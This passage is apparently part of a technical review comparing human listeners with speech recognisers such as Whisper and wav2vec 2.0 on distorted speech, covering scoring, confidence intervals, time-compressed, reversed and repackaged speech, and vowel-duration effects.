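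Finally, the researcher needs enough listeners. The uncertainty in their average score shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many people. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend a small pilot, checks that participants are paying attention, and a published measure of how much participants differ. Excluding careless participants can change the human score. Roa-Dabike and colleagues replaced 13 listeners who had each given up on at least 40 of 100 clips, and the total number of blank answers fell from 2,007 to 1,636. A researcher should set the exclusion rule before seeing the results, because a rule chosen afterwards could be used to raise the human average.

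Published comparisons often leave out details such as time limits. According to *HumanVQA* (2026), 49 of 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images reported a human baseline, but only one of the 49 stated a time limit.

### Scoring the answers

A program should apply the same text rules to the listeners' transcripts, the recognisers' transcripts and the correct transcript. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) shows that an apparently sensible rule can still count a correct answer as wrong. The normaliser that OpenAI released with Whisper turns "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225", but turns "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25". If the correct transcript spells out the time and a recogniser writes it in digits, the recogniser gets two errors in three words.

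Such rules can even reverse a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper on English parliamentary speech with and without a prompt that made it spell out numbers. Scored against a transcript with spelled-out numbers, the prompted version had a slightly lower WER, at 8.38% against 8.46%. When they converted the numbers in both the transcript and Whisper's output to digits, the prompted version had the higher WER, at 8.36% against 7.87%.

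Scoring listeners' answers is also difficult because people misspell words. Bosker (2021), in *Using fuzzy string matching for automated assessment of listener transcripts*, notes that speech scientists have no agreed protocol for marking these answers by hand. Bosker (2025) reviews the weaknesses of automatic methods in *Making manual scoring of typed transcripts a thing of the past*. A program that accepts only exact matches needs a list of common misspellings. One that counts shared letters allows for misspellings, but overestimates how much people understood when they understood little. Language models can compare meanings, but may give a low score to an answer that omits only the word "not", such as "Rachel could play the piano".

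Roa-Dabike and colleagues corrected obvious misspellings, expanded contractions and converted every word to phonemes, so that listeners weren't penalised for typing a different word that sounded the same. Their score was the share of the correct words that the listener reported. Unlike WER, it doesn't penalise extra words, so comparing it with a recogniser's WER would be unfair.

Extra words matter because some recognisers occasionally repeat a phrase many times. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) found a clip on which Whisper's WER was 2,161%. One such clip can dominate an average, so they capped each clip's WER at 100%. The uncapped figure is still worth reporting because a user would have to delete the extra words.

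The scores also need confidence intervals. A common method is the bootstrap, in which a program draws a new sample of clips from the test, with replacement, and recalculates the score. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two systems, the program should draw the same clips for both and calculate the difference between their scores each time.

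Resampling single clips shows how much the result depends on the choice of sentences, but not on the choice of speakers. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) notes that a recogniser's scores on several clips from one person may be correlated, and proposes resampling whole blocks of clips together. When each block contains all of one speaker's clips, as in *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026), the confidence interval reflects differences between speakers.

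On 16 whispered messages, Mansoor and colleagues found a word error rate of 34.7% for Zoom's system and 8.8% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe. The interval for the difference ran from 10 to 52 percentage points, but it covered only variation between messages, as all 16 came from one speaker. A comparison with people needs intervals that account for variation between sentences and between speakers, and the human score also needs one for variation between listeners. Mixed-effects models, which *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) recommends over purely descriptive statistics, can estimate variation between speakers and items together.

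### Measuring improvement

A fall in WER is hard to interpret when people and recognisers start from different levels, because someone who makes few errors has little room to improve. The share of the gap recovered allows for this:

share = (WER before exposure − WER after exposure) / (WER before exposure − clean WER)

The denominator is the number of percentage points that the distortion added to the WER, and the numerator is the number that exposure removed. A share of 0 means no improvement, and a share of 1 means that the distorted speech has become as easy as clean speech. The share is negative if performance gets worse. With invented numbers:

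| | WER before | WER after | Clean WER | Fall in WER | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 40% | 22% | 4% | 18 points | 18/36 = 50% |
| Recogniser | 70% | 46% | 6% | 24 points | 24/64 = 37.5% |

The recogniser's WER fell by more points, but the listeners recovered a larger share of the accuracy they had lost to the distortion. This share should appear beside the original error rates, because a listener whose WER fell from 8% to 6% would also have recovered 50% of the loss.

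The tests before and after exposure need different sentences, and half the listeners should hear the two sets in the opposite order in case one is harder. The researcher also needs a control group to account for practice. If this group hears only clean speech during the exposure phase and its WER on lisped speech still falls from 40% to 34%, six of the 18 points come from practice or from hearing the lisp in the test itself. The exposure phase accounts for the other 12, a third of the gap.

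The measure becomes unstable when the distortion adds few errors. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) uses a similar ratio to assess a method for choosing among a recogniser's candidate transcripts. On one collection, the largest possible improvement was 0.31 percentage points, so a change of 0.1 points would have moved the ratio by about a third. If the distorted speech is no harder than the clean speech, the measure is meaningless. In such cases, researchers should report the error rates alone.

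### Auditing the auditory Turing test

In July 2025, Noever and McKee reported that AI systems fail more than 93% of a set of listening tasks that people perform easily. That is the failure rate of the best of the seven systems tested, an audio version of GPT-4o, which got 9 of 131 clips right. Whisper got 6 right through OpenAI's online service, and its base, small and tiny versions got 6, 2 and 1. The other two systems got none. Together, the systems got 24 of the reported 917 tests right (131 clips for each of 7 systems), which gives the stated overall accuracy of 2.6%.

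Noever and McKee also list 262 "tests with errors", which cannot be the number of wrong answers because that was 893. The figure is twice 131, which suggests that two systems returned nothing for any clip, perhaps because of a software fault. This is an inference, but it would explain why two systems scored zero. Without them, overall accuracy would be 24 out of 655, or 3.7%, and the best system's score would not change.

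The category sizes are also unclear. Noever and McKee describe about 20 to 25 clips per category and report 25% accuracy for spatial speech, in which voices seem to come from different directions. With 20 clips and seven systems, 25% would be 35 correct answers out of 140, more than all the systems combined achieved on the whole benchmark. The five category scores they list (25.0%, 17.9%, 10.7%, 3.6% and 3.6%) fit 7, 5, 3, 1 and 1 correct answers out of 28, which would mean four clips per category, each tested on seven systems. If so, each score is based on only four clips, and the systems got almost nothing right in the categories that contain the other 111.

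The human results come from nine volunteers who heard 23 clips and averaged 52%. Individual scores ranged from 30% to 83%, and the 95% confidence interval was 40% to 64%. Narrowing that interval to 5 points either side would take roughly 50 listeners. Noever and McKee call human performance "near-perfect" elsewhere in the paper, which is inconsistent with an average of 52%. They drew partly on earlier studies for tasks such as speech in noise, which may explain some of the discrepancy. They calculated that people were 7.5 times as successful by dividing 52% on 23 clips by 6.9% on 131 clips.

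Noever and McKee don't state a scoring rule. The lowest and highest human scores match 7 and 19 correct clips out of 23, so they may have marked each clip as right or wrong. That would be a harsh test, because a system that gets each word right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would transcribe only 35% of ten-word sentences perfectly. At least one clip is a string of spoken digits, and without a stated rule, readers can't tell whether "zero one six" and "016" counted as the same answer.

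The three Whisper versions that Noever and McKee name are tiny, base and small, which have 39 million, 74 million and 244 million parameters. The largest Whisper has 1,550 million. Noever and McKee attribute the small model's low score to its having fewer parameters than base, but it has more than three times as many. They also treat the online service as another way of running the same model, but OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* that the service ran large-v2, one of the largest versions. If that was still true when they tested it, a large Whisper did no better than base, and size alone does not explain the low scores.

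The evidence on temporal and phonemic distortion, which includes lisps, stretched sounds and spliced syllables, is mostly descriptive. Noever and McKee write that people still understood a sentence with a lisped /s/ while an advanced model misidentified words, but they give no number of clips or error rate for this comparison. Their results suggest that a few systems rarely transcribed a difficult set of clips correctly. The results don't establish how far ahead people are or provide a usable measurement for altered timing or phonemes.

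### When recognisers beat listeners

De Oliveira and colleagues followed more of the procedure and got a very different result. They asked 20 people to transcribe English recordings that were clean, noisy or processed by one of five programs meant to remove the noise. The 30 recordings averaged 11 seconds. Each person transcribed three from each of the seven conditions and could pause and replay them. They applied the same text rules to the transcripts from people and recognisers. The table gives the percentage of words correct, calculated as 100 minus the capped WER, with one noise-removal program as an example.

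| | Clean | Noisy | After noise removal by SGMSE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 95.1 | 85.6 | 69.0 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1 | 70.2 | 68.5 |
| Whisper Base (English) | 97.0 | 85.9 | 68.7 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 73.4 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1 | 94.1 | 77.9 |

Parakeet and Whisper Large v3 Turbo beat the listeners in all seven conditions. Noise worsened the listeners' scores by almost 10 points and Parakeet's by only 2. It worsened scores far more for QuartzNet and wav2vec2, which use CTC without a separate language model. A researcher who had tested only QuartzNet could have concluded that speech recognisers cannot handle noise.

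The listeners scored only 95.1% on clean speech, so the share of the gap needs to be calculated with a measured clean WER. People mishear, forget and mistype words even under good conditions, and assuming a clean WER of zero would understate their recovery. Reference transcripts can also contain mistakes. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), two people's transcripts of the same radio clips differed by a WER of 2.57%. A recogniser's lead of two or three points on clean speech is therefore weak evidence that it recognises speech better than people do.

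The recognisers' lead in noise is larger, but the human score may be somewhat low. De Oliveira and colleagues say only that their participants came from diverse backgrounds, and any non-native speakers of English among them would probably have found the noise harder. We also can't infer from an advantage in noise how the same systems would handle a lisp, which changes the phonemes.

People and recognisers can also get equal scores while making different mistakes. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "human-level" performance, which matches people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which also matches their pattern of errors. De Oliveira and colleagues measured one aspect of this similarity in errors by checking whether people and recognisers did worse on the same recordings. The correlation was 0.74 for QuartzNet and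 0.87 for a compressed version of Whisper Large.

### What transcription can miss

Someone who catches half of a garbled sentence may type nothing, so a transcription test can make people seem to understand less than they do. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) examined an extreme case, audio commands that worked on a recogniser but that no listener could transcribe. Earlier researchers had made such commands and concluded that people heard them as meaningless noise. Lepori and Firestone made new clips with the same method and gave listeners two answers to choose from, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

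Each of the five experiments recruited 100 people, and the hypotheses, sample sizes and exclusion rules were published in advance. On average, 77% of recruits passed the attention and audio checks. In the first experiment, listeners heard each clip forwards and backwards and picked the version that contained English, and they were right 70.6% of the time. When listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was speech, they were right 62.2% of the time.

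Other experiments tested whether people understood the words. Listeners heard a phrase such as "It is no use crying over spilled" and chose the missing last word correctly in 67.6% of trials. Seeing the options on the screen might have helped them recognise what they heard, so Lepori and Firestone repeated the experiment and showed the options only after the clip finished. Accuracy was 69.8% in trials where people played the clip just once.

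A listener could still have chosen "milk" after hearing only "crying". The last experiment therefore used spoken sums such as "six minus two", and listeners chose the right answer in 64.6% of trials. Hearing only "minus" would favour the smaller of the two options. On trials where this kind of shortcut would have given the wrong answer, accuracy was 67.8%, so listeners must often have heard the numbers as well.

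These scores are well above chance, but they don't bring people up to the recogniser's level. If listeners either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 64.6% means they knew it in about 29% of trials. Listeners had appeared to understand nothing in the original task, but the changed task showed that they understood some of the speech.

Machines may also have partial knowledge that doesn't appear in a transcript. Lepori and Firestone leave open how far their argument applies to machines, but many recognisers assign a probability to any transcript, so a similar test is possible. For a lisped "sick", listeners could choose between "sick" and "thick" while the researcher checks which word has the higher probability in the recogniser. A recogniser that writes "thick" but assigns "sick" only a slightly lower probability is closer to the intended word than its WER suggests.

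## Testing altered timing

Audio software can change the timing of a recording without changing the speaker or the words, so each altered clip can be compared directly with its original. Psychologists have used such changes since the 1950s to find out which parts of the signal listeners need, and engineers can test a speech recogniser on the same files.

In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2023) tested four speech recognisers on eight kinds of altered speech. All four had been trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. The researchers altered recordings from its test set, which none of the models had processed in training.

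| Model | Input | Network | How it writes text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | Features from a spectrogram | Recurrent | CTC |
| Silero | Spectrogram | Convolutional | CTC |
| Fairseq S2T | Energies in 80 mel bands | Convolutional layers, then a transformer | Encoder-decoder |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Raw waveform | Convolutional layers, then a transformer | CTC |

(A recurrent network goes through the frames in order and carries a memory forward. A convolutional network combines each frame with a fixed number of neighbours.)

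These models use designs from 2014 to 2020 and got only about 80% of words right on unaltered recordings, far fewer than recognisers from around 2023 get right on clear audiobooks. Newer recognisers may respond differently to altered timing, as they did to noise in de Oliveira and colleagues' test.

Adolfi and colleagues used human results from earlier experiments instead of testing listeners themselves. They plotted the recognisers' errors on matching axes and judged by eye whether the curves had the same shape. This method can reveal a dip or a recovery at a particular setting, but not how much better people perform than the recognisers, because the people heard different sentences.

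### Faster and slower speech

Playing a recording at double speed also doubles its pitch. To avoid this, programs cut the sound into short overlapping pieces, then drop some to speed the speech up or repeat some to slow it down. Pitch, formants, the order of the sounds and their relative lengths stay nearly the same, but absolute durations change. Doubling the speed shortens a /t/'s voice onset time from 70 milliseconds to 35, which could be mistaken for a /d/ in speech at a normal pace.

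Ghitza (2014) writes in *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations* that listeners understand moderately compressed speech without errors, but get more than half the words wrong once the compression factor exceeds about three. In *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*, listeners understood 99.8% of speech at 6.6 syllables per second and 41.9% at 15.6. The limit varies a lot from person to person, with individual scores at the faster rate ranging from 12.5% to 84.4%.

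Listeners also understand time-compressed speech better after hearing some of it. Adank and Janse (2009), in *Perceptual learning of time-compressed and natural fast speech*, describe experiments by Dupoux and Green (1997) in which people heard sentences compressed to as little as 38% of their original length. Listeners understood very little at first but adapted within 10 to 20 sentences. When the compression rate changed partway through, their performance dropped temporarily, although a later study by Golomb and others found no such drop.

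This learning appears quite general. Banai and Lavner (2014) note that it carried over to new sentences and even to other languages. Listeners usually did not reach perfect scores, and Banai and Lavner's earlier training study suggested that too little training was one reason.

Uniform compression imitates natural fast speech poorly. Fast talkers shorten vowels more than consonants and unstressed syllables more than stressed ones, and they run sounds together or leave them out. To compare the two kinds of speech, Adank and Janse recorded a Dutch speaker saying 180 sentences at his normal rate and again as fast as he could. They then compressed each normal recording to the length of its fast version, which averaged 46% of the normal length.

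Forty-two listeners judged whether sentences were true ("Tomatoes grow on plants") or false ("Tomatoes have strong teeth"). After 60 sentences at a normal rate, one group heard 60 naturally fast sentences followed by 60 compressed ones, and the other group heard them in the opposite order.

Both groups got about 95% of the compressed sentences right. On naturally fast speech, the group that heard it first averaged 79%, and the group that had already heard compressed speech averaged 85%. The first group improved from 72% on its first six fast sentences to 88% on its last six. Guessing would give 50%, so if these listeners guessed whenever they didn't understand a sentence, they went from understanding about 43% of the sentences to 77%.

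With compressed speech, the learning appeared in response times. One group responded 185 milliseconds faster to the second six sentences than to the first six, and the other group responded 84 milliseconds faster.

Practice on compressed speech made people more accurate on naturally fast speech. Practice on fast speech did not make them more accurate on compressed speech, but their accuracy on compressed speech was 95%, which left little room to improve. Response times had more room to improve, but they did not depend on which type of speech people heard first either.

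Adank and Janse concluded that both groups adapted to naturally fast speech. However, accuracy in the group that heard it last began at 92%, fell to 75% by the fourth set of six sentences and finished at 87%. The accuracy evidence for adaptation therefore comes mainly from the other group.

Adolfi and colleagues varied the speed of speech from four times slower to four times faster. Like people, the four recognisers did worst at both extremes and lost accuracy more quickly when speech was compressed than when it was stretched.

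The causes may differ between machines and listeners, though. wav2vec 2.0 outputs one character or blank every 20 milliseconds, or 50 per second. If someone reads aloud at 15 characters per second, counting spaces, threefold compression raises the rate to 45 and fourfold compression raises it to 60. At fourfold compression, the model therefore has too few steps to spell out the transcript, however well its encoder represents the sounds. Listeners do not have this limit. The limit cannot fully explain the machine results, because Fairseq S2T produced a similar curve even though its decoder does not tie output to time steps.

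### Reversed and shuffled segments

In local reversal, a program cuts a recording into segments of equal length and plays each one backwards, leaving the segments in their original order. Each segment keeps the same energy at each frequency, but the sounds within it occur in reverse order. The burst of a /t/, for instance, may come before the silence that normally precedes it.

Saberi and Perrott (1999), in *Cognitive restoration of reversed speech*, found that listeners rated speech as having lost half its intelligibility only when the reversed segments reached about 130 milliseconds. These ratings were probably optimistic. *Perceptual Restoration of Temporally Distorted Speech in L1 vs. L2* measured intelligibility directly and found that it had already fallen to 44% with segments of 70 milliseconds. Adolfi and colleagues summarise other human results as showing perfect intelligibility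 with segments of 5 to 50 milliseconds and some understanding beyond 100 milliseconds.

*Perceptual restoration of degraded speech* cites experiments by Ishida and others, who degraded speech both by local reversal and by smoothing out its faster changes in loudness. They found that the length of a reversed segment did not adequately show which of those changes listeners need. This is evidence against converting segment lengths directly into rates per second, as some researchers did to compare them with the rhythm of syllables. The longest tolerable segment therefore may not be the size of the unit in which the brain processes speech.

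Adolfi and colleagues' recognisers closely matched the human curve for reversal. For the three models with a spectrogram-like input, some of the tolerance for short reversals is built in. Playing a sound backwards leaves the amount of energy at each frequency unchanged, so reversing segments much shorter than the analysis window hardly affects the input. wav2vec 2.0 takes in the raw waveform, which every reversal alters, so it presumably learned to disregard the order of events at this timescale.

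Shuffling is more destructive than reversal. A digital recording consists of thousands of measurements of air pressure per second, and a program can randomly reorder the measurements within each short window. This damages the spectrum as well as the timing. Human scores fall at much shorter window lengths than with reversal, and all four models failed completely once the windows reached about 2 milliseconds.

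The limit is so low because randomising the order within 2 milliseconds destroys most patterns that repeat faster than roughly 500 times per second (1/0.002). This includes the second formants of "tea", "cat" and "moo", which lie between 817 and 2,416 Hz. Any system that needs formants will fail at about the same point, whether or not it works like a human ear.

Two further manipulations gave similar curves for people and machines:

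- **Mosaic speech** is the audio equivalent of a pixelated image. A program averages the energy within blocks of time and frequency and uses the result to shape noise. People and recognisers both tolerated this better than local reversal on the same timescale.
- **Chimeras** mix speech with noise. In each frequency band, a program separates the envelope (the slow rise and fall in loudness) from the fine structure (the rapid vibration underneath), and takes one from speech and the other from noise. When speech supplied the envelope, dividing the sound into more bands helped both people and recognisers. When speech supplied the fine structure, more bands made it harder for both.

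In a variant that kept the speaker's own fine structure, reversing only the envelopes impaired recognition less than reversing the whole waveform, again for both human listeners and speech recognition systems.

Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that matching curves may only show where the information in speech lies. If two systems depend on the same part of a signal, removing that part will hurt both, even if they process it differently. The curves for shuffling are especially weak evidence of a shared mechanism, for the reason given above.

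### Regular interruptions

A program can also delete part of the speech at regular intervals, or cover it with noise, while leaving the rest intact and in its original place. Miller and Licklider (1950) did this in *The Intelligibility of Interrupted Speech*. According to Adolfi and colleagues, people recognize speech well with windows of roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, even when a substantial fraction of each window is missing.

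The length of the gaps determines how much speech each one removes. If half of every two-second window is silent, each gap lasts a second and removes about four words. If half of every 50-millisecond window is silent, each gap lasts 25 milliseconds, which is shorter than most phonemes, and coarticulation spreads traces of each phoneme into its neighbours. However, people do moderately badly with the longest windows, recover almost completely at intermediate lengths, do worst at fairly short ones and improve slightly at the very shortest.

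The recognisers' results differed on this test. Adolfi and colleagues divided speech into windows of 2 to 2,000 milliseconds, then either silenced half of each window or masked half with noise 9 decibels stronger than the speech. As the masked windows shrank from 1,000 to 100 milliseconds, some recognisers got steadily worse. They improved quickly as the windows shrank further, and did best at about 50 milliseconds and below. People, by contrast, understand speech well at 100 milliseconds.

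wav2vec 2.0 came closest to the human pattern, though its error rates still differed from people's. Its training may be the reason. Before it learned to transcribe, its developers hid stretches of the input and trained it to pick out the hidden content from a set of alternatives, which is similar to filling in an interruption. It was also the only model that took in raw waveforms, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Adolfi and colleagues point out that Weerts and others (2021), who compared three recognisers with people on a different set of distortions, also found a model of this type to be the most human-like.

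### Repackaging

Interruption removes some of the speech. Repackaging keeps all of it but delivers it in bursts. A program compresses the recording, cuts it into short packets and puts silence between them. If the compression factor is κ and each packet held w milliseconds of the original speech, then

packet length = w / κ

silence needed to restore the original pace = w − w / κ.

Adolfi and colleagues illustrate this with a three-second recording of the words "computational complexity theory". They divided it into 250-millisecond chunks and compressed each one threefold into a packet lasting 250/3, or about 83 milliseconds. Restoring the original pace takes 250 − 83 = 167 milliseconds of silence per packet. The 12 packets contain one second of speech in total, and the added silence lasts two seconds, so the recording is again three seconds long. The individual sounds stay compressed, so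 a vowel that lasted 90 milliseconds now lasts 30.

Ghitza and Greenberg (2009), in *On the Possible Role of Brain Rhythms in Speech Perception*, found that inserting silences into compressed speech helps people recognise words. They synthesised 96 grammatical sentences that made little sense, so listeners could not guess words from the meaning. After threefold compression, listeners got fewer than half the words right. They then cut the compressed speech into 40-millisecond packets and inserted silences of up to 160 milliseconds between them.

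Errors fell as the silences lengthened to 80 milliseconds, then rose as they grew longer. Each 40-millisecond packet holds 120 milliseconds of original speech, so adding 80 milliseconds of silence restores the original pace.

| | Adolfi and colleagues' illustration | Ghitza and Greenberg's best condition |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech per packet | 250 ms | 120 ms |
| Packet after threefold compression | 83 ms | 40 ms |
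| Silence | 167 ms | 80 ms |
| Packets per second | 4 | 8.3 |

Listeners did best over a range of packet rates. Farbood and colleagues (2012) give this range in Ghitza and Greenberg's data as about 6 to 17 packets per second, or silences of roughly 19 to 127 milliseconds. Other researchers have replicated the recovery several times. In the experiment with speech at 15.6 syllables per second, for example, adding silences that slowed the pace to 6.1 also improved understanding.

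All four recognisers made steadily more errors as the silences grew longer, with no improvement when the silences restored the speech's original pace. Adolfi and colleagues report the same failure for every compression factor and packet length they tried.

The published graph shows the recognisers at twofold compression beside a human curve from threefold compression, so a reader can't compare the two at the same setting. People understand speech well at twofold compression and would have had little to recover there. The wider search over settings is stronger evidence of a difference than the graph.

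### Why silence might help people

Ghitza and Greenberg attributed the recovery to brain rhythms. They proposed that the listener's brain follows speech with a rhythm in the upper theta range, which they put at 6 to 12 cycles per second, and decodes roughly one syllable per cycle. On this account, compressed syllables arrive too fast for the rhythm to follow. Adding silence slows their arrival, so the brain has time to decode each packet of speech before the next.

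They found that listeners made more errors when the silences varied in length but still averaged 80 milliseconds, which supports a role for regularity. Extra decoding time alone would not obviously explain this, although some of the irregular silences may have been too short.

Ghitza later tested the account at compression factors of up to eight. Eight listeners heard seven-digit telephone numbers and typed the last four digits. An answer counted as correct only if all four digits were right. At every speed, performance began to break down at about 9 packets per second, when each packet held about one syllable of the original speech. Nine cycles per second is also roughly the upper limit of the theta rhythm.

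Another explanation relies on acoustic landmarks, such as the sudden rise in loudness at the start of a vowel. Compression crowds these landmarks together, and adding silence spreads them out until their spacing resembles that of normal speech. This explanation also predicts the best performance at the original pace, and it can explain why irregular silences hurt performance, since they would put the landmarks in the wrong places.

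Ghitza's results are harder to reconcile with a strict version of the landmark account. The original telephone numbers had seven digits in about two seconds, or 3.5 digits per second. Listeners could follow packets of about one syllable each at up to 9 per second, so they did not need the original spacing. The results would still fit a looser version in which landmarks only need to be far enough apart.

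Another proposal is that the auditory system analyses sound on two timescales at once, about 25 to 50 milliseconds and about 150 to 250 milliseconds. Compression distorts the fine detail, but silence restores the slower pattern, which listeners can use instead. Adolfi and colleagues note that this proposal is compatible with the other two.

Ghitza's experiments and the original one measured only how well people understood speech, so they don't directly show what the brain was doing. The limit of 9 per second also can't be the same for all listeners and material, because at least one person in the experiment at 15.6 syllables per second understood 84% without any added silence. Ordinary sentences also let listeners guess some words from context, which telephone digits don't.

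### Whether the recognisers lacked the right training

Adolfi and colleagues argue that the recognisers failed because they lack an equivalent of these mechanisms. They conclude that more capacity or different training would probably not be enough, because four quite different networks failed in the same way and people succeed without special training. They suggest adding oscillations or other built-in timing mechanisms.

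The models had never processed anything like repackaged speech. Audiobook readers pause between phrases, but they don't fall silent four times a second in the middle of words. All four recognisers were trained on the same audiobooks, so their similar failures could come from the training data as easily as from something missing in every design. A silence inside a word could also resemble the closure of a stop consonant or a word boundary, and the models had not been trained to tell the difference.

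People's success was not entirely "without training", because they have a lifetime of experience with speech broken up by noise and echoes. In Ghitza's experiment, listeners also practised on ten telephone numbers before each condition and had to reach a set score before the test began. The recognisers had no practice, and their weights stayed fixed during testing.

Wav2vec 2.0 can output at most 50 characters per second. This limit might explain why heavy compression harms the model, but it cannot explain why inserting silence did not help, because silence adds output steps. The model either did not use the extra steps or lost more from the silence than it gained.

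Training a recogniser on repackaged speech, as researchers have done with locally reversed speech, would be a more direct test. If its performance then recovered at compression factors and packet lengths absent from its training, lack of experience would be the better explanation. Adolfi and colleagues did not train a model this way, though they suggest using their distortions as training data to make recognisers more robust. Their results also can't be used to predict how recognisers handle people who hesitate or stutter, because these speakers' pauses are irregular and the speech between them is not compressed.

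### How earlier speech changes a vowel

The manipulations so far alter a whole recording. Changing only the speed of the speech around a word can make that word sound like a different one. English speakers usually hold the vowel of "peel" longer than that of "pill", and listeners judge its length relative to the surrounding speech. A 100-millisecond vowel therefore sounds short after slow speech with syllables averaging 200 milliseconds, which favours "pill", and long after fast speech with syllables averaging 80 milliseconds, which favours "peel".

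Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, measured when this influence occurs in a sentence. They synthesised "I heard them say" followed by a word whose vowel was halfway between those of "pill" and "peel". They divided the sentence into 13 windows of 100 milliseconds and sped up or slowed down each window at random. After each of 250 versions, the listener chose one of the two words. Using a method called reverse correlation, they averaged the speed changes separately for each answer to calculate how much the speed of each window had shifted answers towards "pill" or "peel".

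Slow speech between about 800 and 300 milliseconds before the word favoured "pill", as expected, but slow speech in the last 100 to 200 milliseconds favoured "peel". Perhaps listeners treat the sounds just before a word as part of the same slow stretch as the word, and so hear its vowel as long.

The pattern was almost the same for native speakers of English, French, Mandarin and Japanese. It also appeared when English and French speakers chose between the French words "pull" (sweater) and "poule" (chicken). Tuttösí and colleagues tested every window separately without correcting for the number of tests, so a single significant window would be weak evidence, but the same crossing in every group is much less likely to be due to chance. They used only one introductory sentence in each language, so the exact crossing point may depend on its wording.

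A second experiment used words with normal vowels. French speakers recognised "peel" 77% of the time at the original timing. They recognised it 98% of the time when the speech before it was faster and the word itself slower, and 43% of the time when these changes were reversed. The changes had little effect on native English speakers, because they could already identify the words from their formants.

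Native speakers did use timing when the formants were unclear. They recognised the synthesiser's poor "fool" only 32% of the time, but the helpful timing raised this to 66%. They also became sensitive to timing when Tuttösí and colleagues added distortion, echo and crowd noise to "pill" and "peel".

### Whisper's response to slower words

Tuttösí and colleagues then built a speech synthesiser that slows selected words. It stretches words with longer vowels, such as "peel", "fool" and "cot", to 1.6 times their baseline length, but does not stretch words such as "pill", "full" and "cut". The slowing begins about 200 to 300 milliseconds before the word. Fifty-six French speakers heard sentences like "She kept mentioning cot during the conversation" and picked the missing word from four options.

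In sentences with one such word, this targeted slowing cut errors on the longer vowels from 60% to 29%. Slowing the whole sentence cut them only to 38% and raised errors on the shorter vowels from 17% to 30%. Listeners did not notice what had helped them, and they rated short-vowel words as easier to understand when the synthesiser had stretched them, even though they made more errors on those words.

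Whisper received the same sentences and about 40 more. *You Sound a Little Tense* (Tuttösi, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) had already reported results from this test and identified the model as the medium-sized multilingual version. The table gives the figures from that paper. The listeners' results are for sentences with two target words, and Whisper's are for all target words. The last column is calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with a total of 98 words.

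| Version of the speech | French listeners' errors | Whisper's errors | Whisper's errors that swapped the paired vowels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.3% | 21.4% | 15 of 21 |
| Whole sentence slowed | 19.8% | 19.4% | 7 of 19 |
| All target words slowed | 24.4% | 22.4% | 7 of 22 |
| Only longer-vowel words slowed | 15.2% | 24.5% | 7 of 24 |

Targeted slowing helped the listeners most but gave Whisper its highest error rate. The differences for Whisper are small, though. Out of 98 words, it got two fewer wrong than at baseline when the whole sentence was slowed, and three more wrong with targeted slowing. In the 2026 paper, Tuttösí and colleagues give Whisper a lower error rate of 16.4% with the whole sentence slowed, and describe targeted slowing as barely better than the baseline. But they also report that 68.4% of the errors with the whole sentence slowed fell outside the vowel pair.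 That matches 13 errors out of 19, and 19 errors in 98 words is 19.4%, so the earlier figure of 19.4% is probably correct. They found a significant benefit from slowing the whole sentence only in sentences with one target word (p = .043).

Slowing the speech changed the kinds of error Whisper made more than the number. At baseline, 15 of its 21 errors were confusions such as "pill" for "peel". Targeted slowing reduced these to 7, but other errors rose from 6 to 17. Slowing the whole sentence also raised the number of other errors, to 12, such as "peaked" for "peel". Tuttösí and colleagues concluded that Whisper does not use duration as people do. More specifically, the counts suggest that slowing a word made Whisper less likely to confuse the paired vowels but led to new mistakes that cancelled the benefit.

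The listeners compared with Whisper were learners of English, who depend on duration more than native speakers do. A recogniser that identified vowels mainly from their formants would resemble a native listener in this respect. But native listeners used timing when they could not identify a vowel, and Whisper's 21% error rate suggests that it often failed to identify them. No native speakers took the final test, so we don't know how they would have compared with Whisper. The tasks also differed, since people chose from four words and Whisper could write anything.

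Tuttösí and colleagues suggest that Whisper may behave this way because its attention mechanism handles timing differently from people, or because its training speech contained too few changes of pace for it to learn how they affect vowels. As with repackaging, the test does not show whether the model's design or its training data is responsible.

This result matters because companies that develop synthetic voices often use a recogniser's error rate in place of listening tests. For these sentences, a ranking based on Whisper's error rate would have put the version that French listeners understood best in last place.

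## Testing replaced phonemes and spliced syllables

Changing the speed of a recording leaves its phonemes in order, so the correct transcript stays the same, but a lisp can make it unclear which transcript is correct. If a speaker says "thick" and means "sick", someone taking down a message should write "sick", while a speech therapist needs to know that the speaker said /θ/. A recogniser that corrects every lisp without marking the change would be ideal for taking messages but useless to the therapist. Researchers have tested systems on both recovering the intended word and reporting the sound actually made, and a system can be good at one and bad at the other.

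### Making the recordings

Some speech synthesisers accept phonetic symbols in place of ordinary spelling. A researcher can enter the sounds of "thick" in place of "sick" and keep the voice and the other words the same. Maye and colleagues similarly changed the vowels of a whole story. Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues (2026) used Amazon's Polly synthesiser this way in *PEDBench*. They chose the consonant errors, including /θ/ for /s/, with a speech-language pathologist.

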